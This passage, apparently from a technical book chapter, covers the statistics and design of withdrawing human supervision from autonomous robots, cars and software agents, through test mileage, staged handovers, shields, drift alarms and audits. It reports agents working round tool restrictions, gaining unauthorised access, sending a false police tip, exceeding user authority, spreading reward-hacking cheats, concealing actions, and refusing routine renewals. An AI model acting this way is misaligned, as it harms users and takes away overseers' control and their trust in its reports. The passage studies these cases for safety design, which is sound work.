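Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

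p ≈ 3/N.

After 3,000 unsupervised runs without harm, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 causes harm. This would nearly rule out the hypothetical rate of one catastrophe in 500 runs, because a robot with that rate would complete 3,000 runs without a catastrophe only about 0.25% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate of harm is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without harm, or more than 16 years at 50 runs a day.

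The upper limit rises from 3/N to about 4.7/N after one harm and to about 6.3/N after two. A hospital that sees one harm therefore needs about 4,700 runs in total to support a limit of one in 1,000.

After a harm, the hospital might prefer to fix the cause and restart the count from zero. That is reasonable if the fix works. Otherwise, a hospital that restarts after every harm will eventually approve an unsafe robot by chance. A robot that harms someone in one run in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without harm on any one attempt, and about an even chance of doing so at least once in 14 attempts.

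The runs also have to resemble the work the robot will do alone. Three thousand daytime runs are weak evidence of how it will perform on the night shift, and 3,000 trips along one corridor mostly test how it handles that corridor.

### Why clean supervised runs count for less

Suppose the supervisor prevents a share q of the harms that the robot would otherwise cause. Harm then occurs in only p(1 − q) of the runs, so N clean runs support the limit

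p ≤ 3 / (N × (1 − q)).

If the supervisor prevents 95% of harms, 3,000 clean runs support an upper limit on p of only one in 50. If the supervisor prevents all of them, the record puts no limit on p. A clean record is therefore better evidence about the robot when the supervisor is careless, though using a careless supervisor is a bad way to collect evidence.

The hospital doesn't know q either, because after a takeover it can't see what the robot would have done next. It could count every takeover near a patient as a harm, which would be safe but far too pessimistic. Simulation can give a less pessimistic estimate.

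### Simulating what would have followed a takeover

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published an early example of this method. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, and 65,000 miles with nobody there. For each takeover, they estimated what would have happened without it:

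1. They gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with its sensor recordings, and simulated where the car would have gone.
2. They checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else on the road.
3. If it did, they replaced the other person's recorded movements with a model of how people avoid collisions, including their reaction times and the limits of braking and steering.
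4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from the speed and angle of impact and what the car had hit.

The third step prevents false alarms. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps driving. In the recording, the car behind has no reason to slow. In the simulation, the first car keeps braking and the recorded car behind would run into it, although a real driver would probably have braked too.

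| | Actual | Simulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| Contacts severe enough to set off an airbag | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Most takeovers had nothing to do with safety, and more than 99.9% led to no contact in simulation. But five of the eight most serious contacts reached that severity only in simulation, so counting only real crashes would have made the cars look much safer than they were. None of the 47 contacts would have been likely to cause a severe injury, and nearly all involved a mistake by another road user.

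Schwall and colleagues describe such simulations as informative but not definitive. Their model gives each road user a single response, but real people react at different speeds, and a difference of a few tenths of a second can determine whether two cars collide. Waymo also evaluated its cars with models it had built itself.

They simulated each takeover with the software the car was running at the time. A newer version would probably have done better, but developers had already used those takeovers to improve it. The hospital could similarly overestimate the robot's safety if it trained the robot on its 200 corrections and then tested it by replaying the same 200 situations.

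The method would also be harder to use in a hospital. Waymo could calibrate its models with data on real crashes and near misses. To simulate a takeover at a lift, the hospital would need to know how a patient with a walking frame reacts to a robot, and it probably has no comparable records.

### Why mileage alone cannot settle the question

Even with a complete count of harms, the worst ones may be too rare to measure. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles it would take to measure road deaths. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate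 to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires data on around 96 deaths.

The 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix study could at best support an upper limit of one severe injury per two million miles. Even Waymo's more recent total of 200 million driverless miles is short of 275 million, and those miles span several versions of the software.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up faster. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported that the company's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than the researchers estimated human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

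Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports a Hunter College analysis that put Waymo's national rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries at 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the rate was more than three times as high.

Both results could be correct because they use different comparisons. For-hire drivers in New York are professionals and work on different roads from Waymo's cars. Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities, which is the better way to judge whether a car drives more safely than the people it replaces, though the study would be more convincing if a group other than Waymo had done it.

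Regulators sometimes set a minimum mileage. The 2025 draft of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' new permit rules requires 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before a company can apply to test cars without one, or 500,000 miles for heavy trucks. Even if the safety driver prevented no harm, 50,000 miles without harm would support only the claim that the car causes harm at most once per 17,000 miles on average. Such a minimum can keep out immature systems, but meeting it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

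Companies therefore combine mileage with other evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Walford, the truck company Aurora completed its internal safety case for ten commercial routes, and its trucks had driven nearly 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026. At best, that mileage could support a claim of no more than one harm per 147,000 miles, so Aurora needs other evidence to argue that crashes are rarer than that.

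### What a formal certificate adds

A mathematical proof can cover situations that never come up in testing. In *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to steer a small vehicle by copying a slower controller that calculates the best steering at each moment. They wanted to prove that the vehicle would return to its path after a disturbance.

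Their proof describes the vehicle by a list x of four numbers: how far it is from the path, how far its heading is off, and how fast each of these is changing. It combines them into a single measure of error,

V(x) = xᵀPx,

where P is a table of weights that makes V positive whenever the vehicle is off course. If V gets smaller at every step, the vehicle must eventually return to the path.

This is hard to check because the network's response isn't a simple multiple of its inputs. But the slope of each unit's response always lies between 0 and 1, so Vu and colleagues can combine the vehicle and the network in one matrix. If the largest eigenvalue of that matrix is negative, V shrinks from every starting point in the model. The safety margin is the absolute value of that eigenvalue.

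They then used this check in *certified DAgger*, which works like ordinary DAgger except that only a policy with a certificate may drive. If a retrained policy fails the check, the system adjusts it until it passes or keeps the previous one. This partly solves a problem with ordinary DAgger, which learns about bad situations by letting a possibly unstable policy get into them.

On an indoor track, the vehicle's typical distance from the path was 5.65 cm with plain behaviour cloning, 4.66 cm after DAgger and 3.88 cm with the full method, compared with 4.15 cm for the expert. All six learned policies, including plain cloning, received certificates, with margins from 0.0214 to 0.0362. Passing therefore didn't distinguish better policies from worse ones, although the best policy had the largest margin.

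The vehicle moved at only 0.15 metres per second, and the expert controller could still take over while the learner was collecting data. The proof covers a simplified model with small steering angles and leaves out the camera that finds the lane. In the proof, the network receives the four error numbers, but on the vehicle it received eight inputs, including the curve of the road and the previous steering command. The certificate therefore applies only to the model, and the real vehicle could behave differently.

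A hospital could use a certificate for something narrow, such as a proof that the robot always stops within half a metre after a brake command. The hospital would still have to check the brakes and the floor, but it wouldn't need 300,000 runs to test every combination of speed and load. Such a proof wouldn't show that the robot recognises a patient, so the hospital would still need clean runs to test that.

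### Five stages of withdrawal

A hospital can withdraw the supervisor in stages, using evidence from each stage to decide whether to begin the next. It needs this evidence because no practical amount of testing can rule out the rarest harms in advance.

| What the human does | What justifies the next stage | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work while the agent only proposes | Experts find few harmful differences between the agent's choices and the human's | Proposals get worse after an update, so the developer retrains |
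| Approves each action | Rejections are rare and minor, and reviewers catch errors planted to test them | The agent proposes an action that could have caused serious harm |
| Watches and can take over | Simulated harms after takeovers are below the limit, and the agent behaves the same when it seems to be alone | A takeover prevents serious harm, or takeovers become more frequent |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | Enough clean unsupervised runs support the limit on harm | Any serious harm, or too many errors in the sample |
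| Does no routine review | No further stage | A harm, an update, or a move to a new ward |

The first stage is safe and takes little effort, but the agent sees only situations that the human's decisions lead to. Like a policy that learned from demonstrations, it doesn't see the situations its own mistakes would lead to. When a human approves each action, the agent's choices begin to determine what happens next, and it starts to encounter those situations.

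Approvals are useful evidence only if the reviewer is paying attention. The hospital can measure this by planting errors, which also gives it an estimate of q. If reviewers stop only 14% of planted errors, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, their approvals are almost worthless as judgements of individual actions.

The largest step is from watching the agent work to reviewing a sample of its actions afterwards, because a person can then no longer prevent a harm, only discover it. This is when the handover happens, even if the hospital still employs a reviewer, so this step needs the strongest evidence.

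Sampling works well for common errors. Suppose the robot has met its target error rate of 1% of runs, and a person checks a random 150 of its 1,500 runs each month. The sample will contain 1.5 errors on average. If the hospital brings back the supervisor whenever the sample contains five or more errors, it will do so needlessly in about 2% of months. If the true error rate rises to 5%, the hospital will detect the increase within the first month about 87% of the time.

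Sampling often misses rare harms. If one run in 1,000 harms someone, a monthly sample of 150 runs will include a harmful one in only about 14% of months. The hospital therefore also needs to give every nurse and patient an easy way to report an incident, whether or not the run was sampled.

Before the supervisor leaves, the hospital should decide what would trigger a return to an earlier stage. Once it has reassigned the staff, it will be reluctant to bring them back, and they will be out of practice. It can also choose the stage separately for each kind of action, checking only a sample of the agent's actions in empty corridors and requiring approval for those in occupied lifts.

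Starting small limits the damage if removing the human turns out to be a mistake. In early 2020, according to Schwall and colleagues, Waymo was providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, and only 5% to 10% of them had nobody at the wheel. If the hospital sent the robot out alone on five of its 50 daily runs, a bad robot would do a tenth of the harm each day than if it made all 50 alone, but completing 3,000 unsupervised runs would take 600 days instead of 60.

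### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah allowed a company called Doctronic to renew prescriptions with an AI system. The system can renew about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't prescribe anything new, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides the pilot into three phases:

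1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews it afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

A renewal is a single decision, so the doctor in the first phase sees everything the system was going to do. This avoids the main problem with takeovers, and no simulation is needed. The second phase is a sensible addition to the usual stages because a doctor still checks every case instead of only a sample.

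But the batches are small. If each patient has one renewal and none of the first 250 is harmful, the harm rate could still be as high as 1.2%. No harmful renewals in either batch would support an upper limit of about one in 400.

The agreement lists the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no minimum scores. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the system has to show "consistent safety" before it can move on, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. Reaching 250 patients is therefore not sufficient to move on, but an outsider can't tell what would be enough. There is also no stated condition for returning to an earlier phase, although either side can end the agreement at any time.

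After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, which the state considered unlikely to harm ordinary users.

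About seven months into the pilot, the system was still in the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first published results, it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations.

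The 97% figure is a little high. Only the disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Some second doctors might have objected to renewals that the first had approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

In the remaining 3% of recommended renewals, neither doctor was satisfied. If that rate continued into the third phase and the system issued 1,000 renewals a month, about 30 of them would not satisfy either doctor. Checking a 10% sample would catch about three of those, and by then the patients could already have collected the medicine. Many of the 30 might be harmless, since a doctor who wants more information hasn't necessarily found a danger.

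The system also declined to renew in 28% of cases. Doctors agreed with 69% of these decisions and called the rest overly cautious. Doctronic says it can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who are waiting for routine medicine, but the agreement rates would come from an earlier version of the system. Doctronic should review a new batch of decisions before relying on those rates.

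Doctors' organisations have a more basic objection. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse or needs an examination. The 97% figure measures whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the system had gathered, so it can't show what a doctor would have found by asking a different question.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board called for the pilot to stop, and the board complained that it had heard of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That reason answers the safety concern well for the first phase, but it doesn't settle whether the second phase should begin. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

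The second phase may be changing. The agreement requires a doctor to check all 1,000 cases, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10%. Finding no errors in 100 reviews would support an upper limit of 3% on the error rate, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 reviews.

### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began running some cars without an employee. On 3 September 2026, it put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service there. These cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

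A car without controls makes it harder to go back a stage. If a Model Y starts to drive badly, Tesla can put an employee behind the wheel the next day. In a Cybercab, an employee might be able to stop the car but couldn't drive it normally. Tesla would have to take the Cybercabs off the road, restrict where they go or rely on remote operators.

On the day the service began, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, and whether Tesla did so by deciding that some of the standards don't apply. The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. It may affect whether Tesla can sell or operate the car, but it doesn't assess how well the software drives.

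If the million unsupervised miles that Tesla announced in September had caused no harm, they would support an upper limit on the rate of one harm per 333,000 miles. But they may not have been harmless. Tesla's crash reports from the period before, which Walford summarises, include two collisions with reversing vehicles in Austin and one in Dallas in which a car hit a metal chain across a parking entrance. These crashes sound minor. To calculate a crash rate, an outsider would also need to know how many miles the cars drove in the same weeks and who was on board.

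In a fourth crash, a remote operator was driving. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end street in Houston, and the operator took over, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 miles per hour. Tesla had reported two earlier incidents involving remote operators, in July 2025 and January 2026.

The Houston car was standing still before a person tried to help it. A remote operator sees the scene through cameras and may know little about what has just happened, so they can give worse help than someone on board. A company that replaces an onboard monitor with a remote one should test the remote operators as well as the car, including when many cars need help at once. It should also count crashes under remote control in the service's safety record, because passengers face that risk too.

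### Handovers that nobody decides on

Many users of software agents go through similar stages without deciding to. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions by hand than new users but interrupted more often. In effect, they had moved from approving each action to watching the agent work.

*The Data Is In, and It's Weird*, a commentary on the study, compares users with a pilot who watches the autopilot and takes over when the instruments look wrong. It adds that nobody knows whether users interrupt at the right moments. A higher interruption rate could mean they notice more problems, or that the agent causes more problems when it runs freely.

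Anthropic describes the shift as gradual, which suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". It adds that Claude Code then required approval for every action by default, so some users may have changed the settings to suit themselves as they got to know the product. People who trusted the agent from the start may also be more likely to keep using it, which could contribute to the shift. In any of these cases, approvals could disappear without the agent becoming safer.

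Anthropic also concludes that users give its agents less freedom than the agents can handle. That may be right in terms of how difficult the agents' tasks can be, but an agent that can complete a five-hour task may still, on rare occasions, delete the wrong folder. A measure of task difficulty doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

A user's own experience is weak evidence about such rare harms. Someone who has had 750 sessions without a serious loss, and without having to prevent one, can conclude only that losses occur in fewer than one session in 250. At five sessions a day, that could still mean a serious loss every 50 days.

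Users catch some failures quickly. *The Data Is In, and It's Weird* cites a separate analysis of 1,573 Claude Code sessions, in which users abandoned 26%, most of them within the first minute. But stopping agents that start badly does little to protect users from one that works well for 40 minutes and then deletes something. Summer Yue's email agent had worked for weeks in a small test inbox before she gave it her real, larger one. In a staged handover, she would have treated the larger inbox as a new situation and gone back to approving each deletion.

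An organisation can make these decisions deliberately, for example by letting agents edit files that have a backup while requiring approval for deletions. Anthropic also made a deliberate decision, supported by test data, when it made automatic review the default in August 2026. However, the default applies from a user's first session, before that user has seen how the agent behaves on their own files.

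## Keeping the agent within safe limits after the human has left

Testing can't rule out the rarest harms, so an agent that works alone needs checks that run while it acts. Some checks stop an action before it happens, and others only reveal a problem afterwards. Each check needs a *fallback*, a safe action or mode the agent switches to when it should not continue alone.

### A simple controller that takes over near the edge

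In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the *Simplex design* for machines whose best controller is too complicated to verify. It pairs that controller with a much simpler one that engineers can verify. The complicated controller, in this case the robot's learned policy, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks the machine many times a second and, if it is approaching danger, switches to the simple controller while there is still time to prevent harm. Engineers then have to verify only the simple controller and the switching rule.

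Suppose the hospital robot's simple controller does nothing but brake. The robot travels at speed v = 1.5 metres per second and brakes at a = 1.5 metres per second squared. The monitor and brakes together take up to t = 0.3 seconds to respond, and a person may be walking towards the robot at w = 1.5 metres per second. The monitor has to switch when the person is at a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a) + w(t + v/a).

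The robot covers 0.45 m before the brakes engage and 0.75 m while braking. The person covers 1.95 m in the 1.3 seconds before the robot stops, so d is 3.15 m. If the robot is moving at 0.5 m/s, d is only about 1.2 m. A policy that slows down early in a busy corridor will therefore trigger the brakes much less often.

The monitor reacts to distance and speed, so it works even when the policy is confident but wrong, a case that a novelty signal may miss. But it can't react to a person the scanner doesn't detect, or to medicine left at the wrong desk. Its fallback is to stop the robot, which helps only if the robot is somewhere safe to stop.

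### Shields that remove forbidden actions

A *shield* removes dangerous actions from the policy's options and lets the policy choose among the rest. The shield needs a list of forbidden states and a model of which states each action could lead to.

Looking one step ahead isn't enough. Suppose the robot must never stop in front of a fire door, and a narrow corridor leads only to such a door. Entering the corridor breaks no rule, but the robot can't turn round once it is inside. The shield therefore works backwards:

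1. Start with every state that isn't forbidden.
2. Remove each state in which every available action could lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until the set stops shrinking.

Every remaining state has at least one action that keeps the robot inside the set, whatever other people do. The shield allows only those actions. Step 2 removes the narrow corridor from the set, so the robot never enters it.

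Unlike the Blocker in the Atari experiments, which learned from a person's decisions, the shield can guarantee safety, but only against the listed dangers and only if the model is accurate. If the model doesn't allow for lift doors failing to open, the shield won't protect a patient from a robot stuck in the doorway. When the shield blocks an action, the agent takes the permitted action that its policy ranks highest.

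Software agents are harder to shield because they can often reach the same result in several ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages, and others in which it worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

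Blocking one command does little against an agent that tries another. Cutting the agent's network connection is more reliable because it blocks every route at once. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

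Even that limit needs testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security evaluations. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

### Permissions graded by reversibility

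Nobody can list every harmful action in advance. A developer can instead grade actions by how hard their effects would be to undo:

| If the action is a mistake | Hospital robot | Software agent | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Waits in the wrong bay | Edits a file that has a backup | Act and record it |
| Costly to undo | Takes linen to the wrong floor | Archives many emails | Act, up to a daily limit |
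| Impossible to undo | Hits a patient in a lift | Deletes the only copy of a file | Wait for a person's approval |

The daily limit matters because small effects add up. A user can easily restore one archived email, but sorting out 10,000 could take days.

After a handover, nobody may be there to approve the actions in the last row. If so, the agent queues the action and continues with other work. The developer can also move some actions up a row, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days or holding outgoing messages for an hour, but this helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

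A case in Anthropic's disclosure shows why this can work better than a list of bans. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. As Bot Mutiny reports, they "did not rule out form submissions", and the model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. A rule that treated any message to an outside organisation as irreversible would have stopped the tip, even if nobody had thought of police forms.

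It is easy to misjudge which actions can be undone. Once an agent has read a private file, restoring a backup can't undo that, yet many systems let agents read files freely because reading changes nothing. In one test, an agent looking for a quarterly sales target searched outside its workspace and read a private finance file.

### When the limit is only an instruction

In February 2026, the open-source program OpenClaw, working as an email agent, apparently lost Summer Yue's rule about waiting for approval. The rule existed only as text in the record that the agent condensed. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) adds that she couldn't use her phone to stop the agent. When she later asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and that it had broken the rule. Her question had just reminded it of the rule, so this reply is poor evidence that the rule was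 still in its record while it was deleting emails.

Repeating the rule in the prompt at every step would have made it harder to lose, but the agent could still have disobeyed it. Allowing the agent to read and label messages but not delete them would have enforced the limit whatever the record contained. Yue also needed a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, such as a button on her phone that cut off its access to the account.

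Besides losing an instruction, an agent may exceed the authority its user gave it. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 44 real cases from sources such as news reports, online forums and research papers. For each case, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions went beyond the user's permission. In one case, the user let the agent consult a programming forum to fix an error, but not post there under the user's name.

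They expanded these cases into 286 tasks in ten areas of work and personal life. The test environment didn't block the unauthorised actions, but it always offered a permitted way to finish the task. The agent could also consult a simulated user, who refused any unauthorised action it proposed. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, attempted every task, for a total of 6,864 runs.

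The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness. The rate was almost the same among completed tasks, at 19.1%, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would have no warning. More reasoning effort made no significant difference overall. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures in the user's instructions or the surroundings led to a violation rate of 23.5%, compared with 17.6% for malicious instructions hidden in the same places.

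Agents that consulted the user before finishing went too far in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have helped, but the agents weren't randomly assigned to ask, so greater caution might explain both the asking and the lower rate. In either case, nobody would be there to answer after a handover.

The tasks came from situations that had already led agents astray, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday work. But Zhang and colleagues counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed beforehand, so they may have missed others. The result is a good reason to enforce important limits outside the model, which the test environment deliberately didn't do.

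The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something similar in the July 2026 security test in which Mythos 5 targeted a real developer's software. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and that no real-world harm resulted. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute also hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary products behave this way, but it shows that leaving a limit unstated and unenforced is risky.

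### Drift alarms

The hospital's building, patients and software will change after the handover. A *drift alarm* compares the agent's recent behaviour or surroundings with those from a normal period. It can use a novelty signal or count events such as sudden stops.

Suppose the robot normally makes an average of 20 sudden stops a day, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. An alarm set at 34 or more, roughly three standard deviations above normal, would go off needlessly about once a year. If a new floor surface raised the average to 25, the alarm would go off on only about 5% of days, so the hospital would wait 20 days on average to learn of the change. A second alarm on the weekly total, also set three standard deviations above normal, would have about an even chance of detecting the change each week. Counting stops over a longer period makes small changes easier to detect but delays the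 detection of large ones.

When an alarm goes off, the robot can slow down, return to an earlier software version or go back to supervised work until somebody finds the cause. Drift alarms miss errors that were already present in the normal period, and they cannot prevent a single catastrophic action. They can also miss a gradual decline if the hospital keeps updating its definition of normal.

The choice of what to count matters too, because some changes make an agent's results look better.

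### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when an agent starts to see other agents' work, a change that tests of single agents can't detect. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents running on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code written to cheat could pass it. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it.

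In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A developer who had tested the agents only on their own would have expected about 7% to cheat.

An alarm on how much code passed the tests would miss this, since cheating raises the pass rate.

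Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though nearly all the cheats in the record were labelled as rejected. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. Agents can also learn from the record how to pass the faulty test, which would explain why rejected cheats spread too.

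In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. In one team experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

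Other teams of agents may not behave like this. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

Vaid recommends testing agents while they can see examples of other agents' bad work. It also seems sensible to remove rejected work from shared records instead of just labelling it, and to start new tasks with a fresh agent. Agents that continued in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem 70% of the time. When fresh agents took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents with no earlier exposure.

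### Auditing a sample of decisions

An *audit* examines decisions after the agent has carried them out. Suppose a person reviews a random 5% of them. Any given bad decision then has a probability of 0.05 of being in the sample. If there are 20 bad decisions, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

This probability reaches 0.90 only when there are 45 bad decisions. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad decision in the sample. If they recognise only half, the probability for 20 bad decisions falls to 0.40.

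The hospital can do better by reviewing more of the dangerous decisions. Suppose 1% of all decisions involve an occupied lift or something equally risky, and 15 of the 20 bad decisions are among them. Reviewing all of these and about 4% of the rest takes the same effort as before. The reviewer then sees all 15, and the chance of finding at least one of the other five falls only from 23% to 18%. The hospital should keep the random part of the sample because it may be wrong about which decisions are dangerous.

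Clustering also affects what an audit finds. The UK institute's 19 unsanctioned actions came from only ten of the 122 runs, according to Cyber Daily. A reviewer who read a random 5% of whole runs would have had about a 40% chance of finding at least one of those ten. Sampling 5% of individual actions from all the runs would have given the reviewer about a 62% chance of finding at least one of the 19. But an action can look harmless out of context, so the reviewer might need to read more of the run to recognise that it was unsanctioned.

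An audit also misses anything outside the records it covers. Anthropic found three of its four security incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out a set in which Claude also had internet access. In August 2026, staff discovered the missing set and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, starting with a scan that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found no other cases as serious.

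Software can therefore check every record instead of a sample, although a model used for the review may share the blind spots of the agent it checks. An audit should also rely on logs that the agent can't edit, not on the agent's own account of its work, which may be misleading. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted against a user's clear intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its authority and also tried to deceive or to conceal what it was doing.

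When an audit finds a bad decision, the fallback is to search all the records for similar ones, undo what can still be undone, and return the agent to closer supervision.

### When many agents need help at once

Most of these systems call a person as a last resort. A company may plan for this based on how often each agent needs help on average, but the calls can all come at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

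According to Waymo's figures in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the company's 829 cars in the area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually continued without anyone having to collect it. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

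A hospital could run into the same problem with far fewer robots. Suppose one nurse answers questions from 20 robots, taking half a minute for each question. Normally each robot asks after about 30 minutes of driving, so the nurse is busy only a third of the time. During a power cut, each robot asks after every five minutes of driving. The nurse needs ten minutes to answer all 20 robots once, so each robot drives for five minutes and then waits for about five. With 40 robots, the wait triples to about 15 minutes.

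Waymo said that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That can be enough on a normal day. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, called a stoppage of Waymo's cars an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that their software had failed.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo also told city officials that it had created a system for prioritising problems. Asking humans for fewer confirmations is reasonable if their answers were nearly always the same, and the cars' experience at 7,000 dark junctions should help Waymo check whether they were. But asking less often also removes a human check in unusual conditions, when mistakes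 may be more likely.

Another option is to let one person make decisions for the whole fleet. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, and suggested that remote staff may struggle to clear such a jam if they handle each car separately. A single decision, such as sending all the cars in one street to the same exit, could replace dozens of individual answers, but a mistake in it could affect dozens of cars.

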